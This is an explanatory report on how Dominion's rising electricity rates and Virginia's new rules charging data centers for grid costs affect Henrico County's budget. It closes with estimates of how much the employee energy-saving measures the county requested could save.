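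Some of this construction has little to do with data centers. Legislators endorsed offshore wind in a 2020 clean energy law, well before the AI boom. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 1123* (2026) lets Dominion keep replacing overhead neighborhood lines with underground ones, at an average cost of up to $900,000 a mile. Dominion has also been installing new meters and a new customer information system.

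The SCC granted Dominion a base rate increase of $565.7 million for 2026, of which about $341 million (60%) was for local distribution and $224 million was for generation. Some distribution equipment serves data centers, but much of it is the poles, wires and meters that every neighborhood needs. Neither amount includes transmission, because Dominion collects most transmission costs through Rider T1.

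### How construction costs enter rates

A utility pays for a new line with money from shareholders and lenders, then collects two amounts from customers every year. The first, depreciation, repays part of the line's original cost. The second is a return on the cost not yet repaid, which covers the lenders' interest and the shareholders' profit.

Suppose Dominion builds a line for $1 billion and spreads the cost over 40 years. Under the SCC's order, shareholders supply about 52% of the money and can earn 9.8% a year on it. If lenders supply the rest at 5%, a rate chosen for illustration, the overall return is about 7.5%. In the first year, customers pay $25 million in depreciation and $75 million in return, of which about $51 million is profit for shareholders. By the 21st year, customers have repaid half the cost, so the yearly payment has fallen to $62.5 million. Over the 40 years, they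 pay about $2.5 billion, not counting taxes and maintenance.

Small changes in the allowed profit are therefore worth a lot of money. Dominion asked for 10.4%, the SCC's staff recommended 9.8% and a witness for Clean Virginia recommended 6.01%. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members pay some of Dominion's largest bills, wanted 8.9%. Choosing 9.8% over 10.4% cut the 2026 increase by $65 million. Even so, DiGangi reported in November 2026 that the rate increase had added $137 million to the net income of Dominion's parent company.

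The long repayment period also creates a risk for other customers. If a data center closes after five years, the utility still has 35 years of costs to recover for the line that served it.

The SCC has limited power to reject transmission costs. State law deems the regional grid operator's transmission charges prudent, as the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2023) explained in an earlier Rider T1 case. The commission can still decide how to divide those charges among the customers it regulates, and that division has become the main dispute.

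### How a new customer changes everyone's share

Utilities often divide the cost of power lines and plants among customer groups by their share of peak demand. A new customer takes on part of the existing cost, which lowers everyone else's share, but may also require the utility to build more.

A hypothetical small utility has a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts and fixed costs of $100 million a year. The schools it serves account for 100 megawatts of that peak, so they pay 10% of the fixed costs, or $10 million. A data center then signs up for 250 megawatts. The table shows what the schools would pay in four situations.

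| Situation | Total peak | Fixed costs per year | Data center pays | Schools pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 1,000 megawatts | $100 million | None | $10 million |
| Utility has spare equipment | 1,250 megawatts | $100 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| New equipment costs $25 million a year | 1,250 megawatts | $125 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| New equipment costs $50 million a year | 1,250 megawatts | $150 million | $30 million | $12 million |
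| Same, but the data center uses only half its power | 1,125 megawatts | $150 million | $16.7 million | $13.3 million |

The schools save money if the utility has spare capacity. They break even if new equipment costs the same per megawatt as the old. If it costs twice as much, the schools' payment rises by 20% even though they have changed nothing. In that case the data center also pays the standard rate, but it pays only $30 million after adding $50 million to the utility's costs.

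Regulators can reduce this effect by charging the data center directly for equipment that only it needs, which keeps that part of the $50 million out of the shared total. They can also set a minimum payment. In the last situation, if the utility billed the data center for at least 85% of the power it reserved, the schools would pay $12.4 million instead of $13.3 million.

### What studies say about the effect on rates

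In December 2024 the Virginia legislature's audit commission, JLARC, reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* that data centers were covering the full cost of their service under the rates then in force. The commission also expected their growth to raise costs for everyone, because utilities would have to build plants and lines they otherwise wouldn't need. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion could be paying $14 to $37 more a month for generation and transmission, before inflation.

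JLARC made these projections before the SCC created new rules for very large customers, so they are best read as estimates of what could happen without such rules. They are for household bills and do not convert easily into an amount for a school on a VEPGA rate.

An updated cost study in Dominion's 2025 rate case raised doubts about whether data centers were still paying enough. It measured the return Dominion earned in 2024 on the equipment serving each group of customers. Very large, steady users, most of which are data centers, produced a return of 6.28%, the lowest of any group except outdoor lighting. Their return on transmission alone was 3.01%. The other large customers then in the same rate class produced returns of 20.75% overall and 22.41% on transmission.

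These figures are consistent with data centers covering Dominion's expenses, because any positive return means that revenue exceeded expenses. But data centers contributed much less to Dominion's profit than other large customers did. The SCC noted that the study divided transmission costs differently from the method used to set actual rates, so the 3.01% is a rough measure.

Growth in demand does not always raise rates. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2025) found that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew the most between 2019 and 2024. The study attributes this to more customers sharing the cost of existing equipment, as in the second row of the table. It cautions that the pattern may not last if growth requires expensive new construction.

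Dominion's situation in 2026 is closer to the expensive case. Its region is short of generating capacity, and new gas plants cost far more than they did a few years ago. The national finding gives good reason to doubt that every new data center raises rates, but it is weak evidence about how the next several thousand megawatts of demand will affect rates in Virginia.

### The rate order of November 2025

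Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* reported that Dominion sought the increase because its base rates had not changed in several years. Bills had risen through riders instead. The SCC granted about two-thirds of the total Dominion requested.

| | Dominion's request | SCC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in yearly revenue, 2026 | $822 million | $565.7 million |
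| Further increase, 2027 | $345 million | $209.9 million |
| Typical household's monthly bill, 2026 | Plus $14.73 | Plus $11.24 |
| Typical household's monthly bill, 2027 | Plus another $4.84 | Plus another $2.36 |
| Allowed profit on shareholders' money | 10.4% | 9.8% |

Many people who commented on the case believed households were being asked to subsidize data centers. The SCC replied that Dominion, like other businesses, also faced rising costs for materials and labor. But it agreed that the size and number of new data centers posed challenges "not seen in decades, if ever."

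The commission therefore reduced Dominion's forecast of spending on data centers. It counted only projects with an electric service agreement or a signed or pending construction letter, and excluded those still at the engineering stage. If more data centers go ahead, Dominion can ask to recover the extra cost later.

The SCC left the existing method for dividing the cost of power plants in place for 2026 and 2027. It told Dominion to develop three alternatives for its next rate case, which the company will file in 2027 for rates starting in January 2028. Some accounts of the order make its effect on generation costs sound more immediate than it was.

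The existing method, called "average and excess", is based on each group's average use and how far its peak exceeds that average. One of the alternatives must give weight to each group's demand at the system's peak in at least six months of the year.

Counting the peaks of more months would tend to shift costs toward data centers. Suppose homes and data centers each use 100 megawatts in the year's peak hour. If only that hour counts, each group pays half. If the peaks of six months count, homes might average 80 megawatts because the weather is milder, while data centers stay at 100. Homes would then pay 44%. Schools and offices might benefit less than homes, depending on how much power they use in the other months.

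Clean Virginia's *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026) argues that Dominion assigns too much of its generation costs to households. The group also argues that data centers and poorly controlled utility spending may both be raising transmission costs, and it recommends technology that gets more out of existing lines.

Costs can also shift through two special rate schedules that let some large customers, often data centers, pay a market price for generation instead of the standard rate. When the market price is lower, those customers may contribute less toward Dominion's plants. But they can also help other customers by taking on the market risk for power that Dominion would have to buy anyway. The SCC allowed both schedules to continue but told Dominion to limit participants' demand to the amount of power and capacity the utility lacks.

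### Minimum payments for the largest customers

The same order created a rate class called GS-5, which starts on January 1, 2027. It covers sites that use or reserve at least 25 megawatts and have a load factor of at least 75%. Few customers besides data centers use that much power so steadily. (The legislature later allowed factories and warehouses with at least 200 workers to stay on their old rates, if they asked by July 1, 2026.)

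A GS-5 customer must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity it reserves and at least 60% of the generation capacity, even if it uses less. A data center that reserved 100 megawatts but used only 40 would pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation.

New customers also sign a 14-year contract, which includes up to four years to reach their full demand. A customer that leaves early must pay an exit fee covering the remaining minimum charges. With three years' notice, a customer can give up 20% of its reserved power for free, and another 30% if a different customer agrees to take it.

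Dominion will hold collateral in case a customer cannot pay. The starting amount is $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt site. A company with strong credit can reduce the collateral for a site that size to $45 million. Dominion returns one-fourteenth of the collateral each year.

These rules mainly protect other customers from paying for equipment that a data center reserves but does not use. They offer less protection when a data center uses all of its power but requires expensive construction. The minimum payment for generation also excludes the cost of capacity from PJM's auctions.

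Many existing data centers are exempt from some of the rules. Those that Dominion served before 2016 do not have to make the minimum payments. The long-contract and collateral requirements apply only to customers that sign an electric service agreement and begin service in 2027 or later. Dominion already had more than 12,000 megawatts under such agreements in October 2026, so those two requirements may not apply to much of the expected growth.

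In *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025), the Southern Environmental Law Center highlighted the new class's much stronger financial requirements as one of several steps meant to ease the burden on households. It described the overall increase as substantial but well below what Dominion had requested.

### Paying for lines that serve one data center

The SCC looked at transmission next because of the cost study. Its decision came on July 31, 2026, although most news coverage appeared in August.

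Until then, Dominion had spread the cost of data centers' substations and connecting lines across all its customers. At the July hearing, SCC attorney Andrew Major said that any method of dividing the total would leave "a glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers, as DiGangi reported in *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation* (2026). His point was that the total would still include equipment that serves only one customer.

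SCC staff, the Piedmont Environmental Council and Old Dominion Electric Cooperative proposed a "but-for" test, under which a data center would pay in advance for any line that Dominion would not have built without it. Governor Abigail Spanberger's administration took the same position, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure* (2026). Governors rarely intervene directly in utility cases, but Spanberger's chief energy officer, Josephus Allmond, filed comments on July 9, and Democratic legislators sent a letter in support.

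Dominion and the technology companies argued that the SCC should wait to see how GS-5 and its other recent changes worked, Aton reported in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (2026). Google and Amazon were willing to accept upfront payments as long as the payments remained voluntary. Amazon wanted developers to have the right to pay for their own equipment in exchange for a faster connection. Under a voluntary system, developers who paid would have been connected faster, but those in no hurry could have left the cost to other customers.

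The SCC made it mandatory for new or expanding large customers to contribute toward the substations and lines built to connect them. The rule will not apply to past projects, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. The contribution covers the part of the cost that the customer's regular transmission charges would not repay. An upfront payment also reduces the amount on which Dominion can earn a profit, since the company does not invest that money itself.

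The SCC also changed how Dominion divides the remaining transmission costs. Dominion had proposed dividing them by each group's demand during the peak hour of each month of the year. The SCC approved that method with an adjustment for minimum demand. This lowers the household share by up to 2.84% and raises the share of one class of large customers by up to 4.33%. A typical household's transmission charge rose by $0.94 a month instead of the $2.90 Dominion had proposed, according to Utility Dive's *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (2026).

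Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition said that large users were already paying for more of the grid and that the order would probably speed this up. Dominion's spokesperson, Jeremy Slayton, said that Virginia already had "among the strongest protections in the country" for households and that the new policy would add to them. Slayton's description is hard to reconcile with the testimony of SCC staff, who had found a large subsidy still in place that month.

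The largest unresolved question is who should pay for lines farther from the data center. When a data center opens, Dominion may have to strengthen parts of the grid many miles away, and several customers may have contributed to the need. The SCC acknowledged that its new policy might not cover every such case. It may consider charging these costs to individual data centers or spreading them across the GS-5 class.

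Those projects could cost much more than the connecting lines. Chris Miller, president of the Piedmont Environmental Council, called the order "an important first step" but pointed out that it doesn't assign the cost of new gas plants or of billions of dollars in other transmission projects. His colleague Michael Barber was more enthusiastic, noting that the law had given the SCC only about three months to decide. Aton's report said the public was expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on details the SCC had yet to settle.

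Dominion had until late October 2026 to file the new policy. DiGangi reported in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (2026) that Microsoft reserved its right to appeal and that the deadline to do so was in November.

### The legislature's new law and tax

Legislators considered going further than the SCC. An early version of Senate Bill 253 would have directed Dominion to propose charging the GS-5 class for all the capacity it buys through PJM's auctions. It would also have assigned that class the cost of financing new distribution equipment for large customers until the equipment was in use.

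In February 2026 Senator L. Louise Lucas asked the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) how this would affect bills in 2027. The commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026) gives staff estimates, which assume that the commission approves the proposal.

| Customers | Estimated change in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Typical household | $5.52 less a month |
| Small to large business classes | About 3% to 4% less |
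| GS-5 | 15.8% more |
| State government accounts | $8.3 million less a year |
| Local government accounts | $19.1 million less a year |

The last line is one of the few official estimates of how much such a change would save local governments. If Henrico received 3.7% of the $19.1 million, the same as its share of VEPGA's bill, it would save about $700,000 a year. That is more than the roughly $450,000 the county will pay from July 2027 for the one capacity charge VEPGA has itemized, so local governments' rates may include other capacity costs. However, the SCC's estimate also includes the savings on financing.

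Chapter 1123, which Spanberger approved in May, does not contain this requirement. It directs the SCC to take "all measures to reasonably ensure" that other customers do not subsidize those using 25 megawatts or more. The commission must apply that standard when it sets Dominion's generation and distribution rates, but it can choose the method. On June 30, Spanberger held a signing ceremony for a package of energy bills. One aim of the package is to keep data centers from driving up families' costs, according to ARLnow's *Governor Spanberger Signs Legislation to Address High Energy Costs & Rejoin RGGI* (2026).

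The legislature also taxed data centers' electricity at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour. The tax settled a long dispute over whether to end the sales tax exemption on their computers. Legislators kept the exemption, capped the new tax and made it temporary, according to Aton's *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (2026).

At that rate, the five AI buildings at White Oak would owe about $21 million a year on 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what Henrico County used to pay for all its own electricity. Dominion's forecast for 2026 implies about $410 million a year from all the data centers it serves. The cap could reduce both amounts.

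None of this money goes to Dominion, so it does not pay for power lines or reduce anyone's electricity rates. The state has used it for health care, and Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, wrote that it helps reduce premiums for 200,000 Virginians. He also warned that the arrangement could give the state a financial interest in more data centers being built.

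In December 2026 Mitchell Cornett, a Republican delegate from Grayson County, proposed a bill for the 2027 session that would return the tax revenue to customers as credits on residential electric bills, according to Electric 94.9's *New bill proposal in VA would give credits on residential electric bills* (2026). If the tax did raise $410 million, dividing it among Virginia's roughly 3.4 million households would give each about $10 a month.

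Democratic leaders in the state Senate consider the bill unlikely to pass, as Beyer reported in *Cornett says he'll introduce a bill* (2026). The case for the credits is that data centers have raised the cost of electricity, so the tax should offset it. But the state would need another source of money for health care. Even if the bill passed, Henrico's schools and offices would receive no credit, because it covers only residential customers.

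### Whether the protections reach VEPGA's members

The SCC's orders do not set VEPGA's rates, but they may affect the costs behind them. Dominion first divides its costs between customers whose rates the SCC regulates and others, such as state agencies and local governments. It then divides the first group's share among households, businesses and very large users.

A change in the second step does not help Henrico. In July the SCC moved some transmission costs from households to large customers, but the portion it was dividing does not include VEPGA's members. Chapter 1123 has the same limit. It protects "other customers of the utility", which could describe a county, but the SCC applies it in rate cases that do not decide what counties pay.

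Upfront payments could help VEPGA's members because when a data center pays for its own substation, Dominion has less to recover from its other customers, including local governments. The minimum payments could also help if Dominion counts them when it calculates the cost of serving VEPGA. Whether the savings reach Henrico would depend on how VEPGA and Dominion negotiate the next contract.

The current contract does not appear to include an automatic benefit. Burr and Lord give what they call a complete list of the issues it addresses. The list includes a promise that members will share in any benefit or cost from the NextEra merger, but nothing similar for GS-5 or upfront payments. Dominion had already won approval for GS-5 when the talks began, but the transmission order came two weeks after the parties signed.

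VEPGA's base rates are also settled for the next two years. The upfront payments will apply to future projects, and even if they reduced Dominion's costs right away, members would probably have to wait until July 2028 for lower rates.

By then VEPGA will have more evidence to bargain with. The SCC should have decided by the end of 2027 whether to divide power plant costs differently. Dominion must also give VEPGA a rate comparison in February 2028, which should help show whether households have gained from the new rules and local governments have not.

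## The county budget: electricity costs and data center taxes

Henrico can afford an extra $5 million for electricity. The county had already budgeted for part of it, and data centers pay several times that much in local taxes each year. But the increase came in a year when state school aid fell short of early estimates and every department had to find savings. The county has also committed much of its data center revenue to housing and tax cuts.

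### The size of the increase

Henrico's general fund, which pays for schools, police and most other services, is about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2027 (FY27). The extra $5 million is about 0.4% of that.

Henrico's real estate tax is 83 cents per $100 of assessed value, and each cent raises about $6 million a year, according to Henrico County's *Fiscal Wellness* (2026). To raise $5 million, the county would have to increase the rate by about 0.8 cents. The median price of a single-family home in the county was $420,000 in April 2024, according to Axios' *Henrico's $60M plan to transform affordable housing* (2024). The owner of a house assessed at that amount would pay $35 more a year. The supervisors left the tax rate unchanged.

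The $5 million increase looks larger next to the money available for new spending. It equals about one-ninth of the general fund's growth, which was 3.3%, or about $45 million. About 83% of that growth was for education and public safety, according to Henrico County's *Henrico's proposed budget prioritizes investments in education, public safety, facilities* (2026).

### What the county had budgeted for electricity

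The supervisors received the proposed budget on March 10 and adopted it on April 14, two months before VEPGA's members learned the final rate. They had some warning of a large increase, from VEPGA in February and from VACo (2026) on April 10.

Budget staff allowed for higher rates, though apparently not for the whole increase. The schools chapter of the approved budget, Henrico County's *Education*, includes $3 million for utility rate increases in existing, new and renovated buildings, but does not separate electricity from other utilities.

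The Henrico Citizen gives the best figure for electricity alone. It reported that the schools had budgeted "$14.6" for it, almost certainly meaning $14.6 million, which was 17% more than the year before. If so, the previous budget was about $12.5 million and the increase about $2.1 million, which fits within the $3 million for all utilities. Subtracting that previous budget from the county's earlier $20 million bill leaves about $7.5 million for its other buildings, a plausible split for a county with 74 schools and education centers.

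If the schools use as much electricity as before, a 25% increase brings their cost to $15.6 million, $1 million more than they budgeted. The gap for other county buildings is harder to estimate because the Citizen found that the Buildings and Grounds budget also allowed for rising utility rates, but didn't report the amount. The table therefore uses a range, from that budget covering none of the increase to covering all of it.

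| | Schools | Other county buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost before July 2026 | $12.5 million | $7.5 million | $20 million |
| Cost after a 25% increase | $15.6 million | $9.4 million | $25 million |
| Budgeted for FY27 | $14.6 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gap | $1 million | $0 to $1.9 million | $1 million to $2.9 million |

The $5 million in Vithoulkas's email is thus the rise in electricity costs from one year to the next. The budget gap is smaller, because the schools alone had set aside about $2.1 million for the increase before he wrote. To close their own gap, the schools would have to cut their electricity costs by about 6%.

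The gap could be larger for two reasons. The county expected to finish a renovation and two replacement schools and to open an environmental education center, so some of the $2.1 million may be for additional electricity use. Last year's budget may also have been too low. Henrico County's *Amendments to FY2025-26 Annual Fiscal Plan* (2026), dated June, added $2 million for maintenance, repairs and utilities in county buildings. It gave the schools another $8.56 million for the same kinds of costs and for a staff career program. Both amounts were for the year before the new rate took effect, and neither lists electricity separately.

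In the amendments, Henrico covered overspending by taking the $2 million from its fund balance, which is money left over from earlier years, and the schools' share from meals taxes and state revenue that the county had not yet assigned. The same document provided $11.5 million for police, fire and sheriff's staffing, mostly overtime. Since Henrico could find that much at the end of a year, it could probably cover an electricity gap of $1 million to $2.9 million, though it would have less left for other emergencies.

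The July 2027 increase will be easier to plan for because the supervisors will know about it when they write the FY28 budget in the spring.

### Other pressures on the budget

Electricity was one of the smaller problems in the FY27 budget. State aid for Henrico's schools came in $12.3 million below initial estimates, according to Henrico County's *April 14 meeting recap* (2026). The governor's proposed budget would have cut the county's share by nearly $1.5 million while giving Chesterfield and Prince William counties tens of millions more. When a supervisor asked whether Henrico could appeal, the county attorney said only the General Assembly could change the formula, according to the minutes of the Henrico County Board of Supervisors' *Special Meeting* (2026).

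Home sales and assessments were also weakening. This matters because the county depends heavily on real estate taxes.

Pay was the largest new expense. All county and school employees were due a 3% raise, and the average cost of health coverage, most of which the county pays, rose 5%. Personnel spending in the schools' general fund rose by $21.8 million, more than four times the increase in electricity costs for the whole county.

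To balance the budget, Vithoulkas gave each department a savings target equal to 3% of its FY26 budget. These targets produced $39.8 million of the nearly $59 million in total savings. The schools accounted for $22.9 million.

A department could take a 3% reduction and still have more money than the year before. Henrico County's *Central Automotive Maintenance* starts with the vehicle maintenance department's planned spending of $30.3 million for FY27, then subtracts $871,787, which is 3% of the previous budget. That left the department with 1.3% more than in FY26. The schools' general fund also grew by $25 million, to $789 million, nearly all of it from local revenue.

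But the reductions did limit what the schools could add. Hardy (2026), in *Henrico School Board to vote on county's adopted $971-million schools budget*, reported that the school division would put 62 new positions on hold until it had more money. The adopted budget was about $4.2 million less than the School Board had requested. (The $971 million includes cafeterias, grants and debt payments as well as the general fund.)

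The two boards also argued over about 50 positions for teachers of English language learners. Supervisor Dan Schmitt suggested that the School Board find the $6 million for them elsewhere in its own budget. The $5 million for electricity was only 0.4% of the general fund, but it still mattered in a year when the boards publicly disputed $6 million.

The higher electricity rate did not cause the 3% reductions. The reductions save about eight times as much as the rate increase costs, and the county had announced them by March 10. Vithoulkas mentioned both in his June email, which may have made them seem more closely connected than they were.

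In June 2025 the Henrico county manager's office appointed 19 employees to a Fiscal Wellness Committee and asked them to find about $6 million in savings without layoffs or worse services. By March 2026 the committee had recommended near-term savings of about $4 million, which the rise in the county's electricity bill would more than offset.

### What data centers pay the county

Data center owners pay Henrico two main taxes, one on their land and buildings and another on their computers.

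The county has changed the computer tax twice. Until 2017 it charged data centers its ordinary business rate of $3.50 per $100 of assessed value. To attract the industry, it then cut the rate to $0.40, the lowest among Virginia localities with more than 25,000 people, according to PR Newswire's *Henrico County Board of Supervisors Approves Substantial Tax Rate Cut*. In 2025 the supervisors raised it to $2.60. For a company with $100 million of taxable computers, these changes would have cut the annual tax from $3.5 million to $400,000, then raised it to $2.6 million.

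The county expected the 2025 change to bring in another $13.6 million a year, according to its *Henrico's proposed budget offers sweeping tax relief for homeowners, businesses* (2025). Officials thought the industry would keep growing because the new rate was still below the state average of $3.09 and at least $1 below comparable rates in northern Virginia.

The estimate that an extra $2.20 per $100 would bring in $13.6 million implies that the county expected about $618 million of taxable equipment. At the full $2.60 rate, that equipment would yield about $16 million a year.

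The data centers also pay real estate taxes. In May 2024, when the computer tax rate was still $0.40, Axios reported that Henrico's 16 data centers paid more than $13 million a year in taxes. Adding $13.6 million to that gives roughly $27 million a year, slightly more than the county's entire electricity bill after the increase.

Actual revenue could be much higher than the county's estimate, which it made in February 2025. Three of the five AI buildings at White Oak started up later that year. The five buildings hold the equivalent of 243,000 H100 chips, which would cost $4.9 billion at an illustrative $20,000 per chip. If the county assessed this equipment at a quarter of its cost, the tax would be about $32 million a year. That amount would fall as the equipment aged, unless the owners replaced it.

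Henrico collects almost no tax on the electricity that data centers use. Henrico County's *Approved Tax Rates and Schedule* lists a tax on electricity, capped at $10 a month for commercial and industrial customers. A commercial customer reaches the cap at about 1,240 kilowatt-hours a month, little more than a typical household uses. The new tax on data centers' electricity goes to the state.

### How Henrico uses the money

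In 2024 the county committed $60 million in real estate taxes from data centers to an affordable housing fund, which helps first-time buyers who earn between 60% and 120% of the area's median income. The goal is 750 homes in five years. By August 2026 the county had approved 472, and buyers had completed 85 purchases, according to Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback*.

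The 2025 increase in the computer tax helped pay for lower taxes elsewhere. That year's budget provided $18.3 million in new tax relief, including a cut in the real estate rate from 85 to 83 cents. The $13.6 million from data centers offset about three-quarters of that relief.

*Chesterfield proposes using data center revenue to lower car taxes* (Shaw, 2026) mixes up these two sources. It reports that Henrico put the proceeds of the $2.60 rate into its housing fund, but the county said in 2025 that the rate change would not affect the fund, because real estate taxes pay for it. The article also gives Henrico's old rate as 24 cents, which is Chesterfield's current rate, instead of 40 cents.

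Vithoulkas has preferred to keep new data center revenue out of regular spending. He told supervisors at a board retreat that he had instructed finance staff to leave expected new revenue out of their budget proposals so that the board could spend it on its own priorities, according to Henrico Citizen's *Vithoulkas*. Supervisors suggested mental health care, public transportation, cheaper school meals and lower real estate taxes. Keeping the money separate also keeps ordinary services from depending on an industry that could slow down, but departments then have to find savings in a year when data centers are paying the county more than ever.

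### Whether the revenue outweighs the higher electricity cost

For the county government alone, data center taxes outweigh the increase in its electricity bill. Even if data centers caused the entire $5 million increase, the $27 million they pay in taxes each year is more than five times as much.

That comparison understates how much Henrico benefits from hosting data centers, because the county would pay the VEPGA rate even without them. Richmond has none within its city limits and buys electricity under the same contract. Henrico's data centers add slightly to the regional demand that causes some of Dominion's costs. The 238 megawatts at White Oak's five AI buildings is about 5% of what Dominion expects all the data centers it serves to draw in 2026. If data centers had caused the full $5 million, those five buildings would be responsible for about $250,000, not counting their cooling or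 the county's other data centers.

Every other county in Dominion's territory can make the same calculation. A county that approves a data center keeps the tax revenue, while customers across the region share the cost of serving it. Approvals that help each county's budget can therefore raise rates for the whole region, including places like Richmond that don't get the revenue.

Residents' electric bills may also rise. Before the SCC adopted its new rules, JLARC projected an increase of $14 to $37 a month by 2040. At that rate, Henrico's roughly 115,000 homeowners would together pay between $19 million and $51 million more a year, which could exceed the $27 million the county now collects from data centers. But that revenue should also grow by 2040 if QTS builds its 17 planned buildings, and most of the increase in household bills would happen even if Henrico refused to host any more data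 centers.

Supporters of the industry point to Loudoun County, which expects $1.3 billion in data center taxes in 2027 and has cut its real estate tax rate every year for a decade. Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by the tech industry, presents Loudoun as a model for reducing what households pay. Henrico's revenue is far smaller, and even in Loudoun, supervisors scheduled a vote for September 2026 on whether to pause new data center applications.

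### How other VEPGA members responded

Richmond's FY27 budget shares some features with Henrico's. The city asked departments that report to its chief administrative officer to look for 2% cuts, which saved $4 million, and delayed a 3% cost-of-living raise for some employees until January 2027 (City of Richmond, 2026). It published this plan in March, before VEPGA had reached an agreement, and presented the $4 million as a way to pay for other priorities. The plan is better evidence of a generally tight budget year than of a response to electricity rates.

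Chesterfield, which also buys through VEPGA, wants to return its data center revenue to residents by cutting the tax on cars. Its supervisors were due to vote on the plan in August. Shaw reported that the rate could fall from $3.25 per $100 of value to as little as $1.79 once Google finishes its three planned campuses. Chesterfield taxes data center equipment at less than a tenth of Henrico's rate, and has guaranteed that rate for Google. Lower car taxes would help residents cope with their own higher bills, but would leave the county with no extra money for its schools' electricity.

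Some smaller members are trying to use less power. The town of Herndon began a program of energy-saving projects in 2025 and expects to start counting the savings in its FY28 budget, according to the Burke Connection. The City of Fairfax has adopted stricter standards for municipal buildings, and its new energy manager was due to start looking for improvements in the fall of 2026. Neither gave an estimate of how much of the increase these steps would offset.

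Fairfax County's school board chose a larger investment. *FCPS adds more schools to solar program* (Lopez, 2026) reported that the board approved solar power for 10 more schools in November 2026 and expects the project to save millions of dollars. Solar panels can reduce a school's purchases from Dominion for many years, whereas turning off lights and unplugging chargers depends on employees remembering every day.

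## How much the requested savings could recover

Even if most employees cooperated, the habits Vithoulkas asked for would probably save Henrico about $500,000 a year at most, a tenth of the $5 million increase. Turning things off at night would save less money than it appears to, because it does not lower a building's demand charge. Better lighting and automatic controls could save more, but they require upfront spending.

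### The size of the cut Henrico would need

To offset a 25% price increase, the county would have to use 20% less electricity (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). If the bill falls in proportion to use, each 1% cut in use would save about $250,000 on a bill of about $25 million. Closing only the budget gap of $1 million to $2.9 million would take a cut of 4% to 12%.

The July 2027 increase will make the first target harder to reach. Rates will then be 37% to 40% above their June 2026 level, so the county would have to use 27% to 29% less electricity than before to bring its bill back to $20 million.

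Employees also control only part of the county's electricity use. Ventilation fans, school kitchens and sewage pumps keep running even when employees turn off their lights. If, for illustration, the lights and equipment in workspaces accounted for a quarter of the county's electricity, employees would have to cut their own use by 80% to reduce the total by 20%.

### What the county pays for a kilowatt-hour

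The value of each saving depends on the price of electricity, and the county's solar contracts give a good indication of that price. Henrico County's *Notice of Award/Renewal* (2025), which records an agreement to buy solar power, includes charts that compare the cost of solar with grid electricity at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure is probably an average, because in Henrico County's *Solar Power Purchase Agreement Services Questions & Answers* (2019), from an earlier round, the county told a bidder who asked about prices that the chart used its average rate.

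A 25% increase would raise the 11-cent rate to 13.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is an estimate, because the 11-cent rate dates from 2025 and VEPGA's base rates changed that July. If the county did pay 11 cents until June 2026, it bought about 182 million kilowatt-hours a year with its $20 million.

An average rate also doesn't show the large differences between buildings. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Fairfax County was paying Dominion 9.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for schools, 8.4 cents for government buildings and 7.4 cents for parks. Saving the same amount of electricity could therefore be worth about a third more in a school than in a park.

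### Space heaters

A 1.5-kilowatt heater costs about 21 cents an hour to run at the new price. Vithoulkas put the yearly cost at $150 to $300, which would pay for about 730 to 1,450 hours of use, or 91 to 182 eight-hour workdays. The low end is reasonable for someone who is cold all winter. A heater would reach the high end only by running at full power for most of the working year, and many heaters switch off when the room is warm.

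The county may have calculated its range using a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which $150 to $300 corresponds to exactly 1,000 to 2,000 hours of use. If so, its price was too low and the high end of its range assumed more hours than most heaters run, so the two errors partly cancel out.

Recovering the whole $5 million this way would require removing roughly 17,000 to 33,000 heaters, and the county's thousands of employees are unlikely to own that many. Removing 1,000, a more plausible number, would save $150,000 to $300,000, which is still the largest saving on the list.

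The savings also depend on the season. In summer, the county pays both to run a space heater in an air-conditioned office and to remove the heat it produces. In winter, turning the heater off saves less if the building's main heating has to run more to keep the same person warm.

### Computers, lights, chargers and blinds

The other four requests save much less per device. The table applies the 13.75-cent price to a scenario with high cooperation. The device counts, power use and hours are assumptions, not measurements from Henrico's buildings.

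| Change | Assumption | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Remove space heaters | 1,000 heaters at $225 each | $225,000 |
| Turn off computers | 5,000 desktops that would otherwise idle at 40 watts for 6,760 hours a year | $186,000 |
| Turn off lights | 4,000 rooms with 800 watts of lighting, one hour less on 180 days | $79,000 |
| Unplug chargers and appliances | 20,000 devices that each draw 1 watt all year | $24,000 |
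| Adjust blinds | 3,000 sunny windows, each saving 27 kilowatt-hours of cooling | $11,000 |
| Total | | $525,000 |

The total is about 2% of the county's bill. Computers are the least certain item. A desktop that idles every night and weekend wastes about $37 of electricity a year, but one that draws 2 watts in standby wastes less than $2. If all 5,000 computers went into standby, as the county already recommended, turning them off would save only about $9,000, and the total would fall to less than $350,000.

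Unplugging chargers saves very little. A device that draws 1 watt around the clock costs $1.20 a year to run, and an idle phone charger usually draws less than that. An employee would save far more electricity by giving up a heater under the desk than by unplugging a charger every evening.

These savings would also fade as employees forget, move to other offices or leave the county, and their replacements may never have seen the email. A one-time setting that puts every computer to sleep after 20 minutes would avoid most of this problem.

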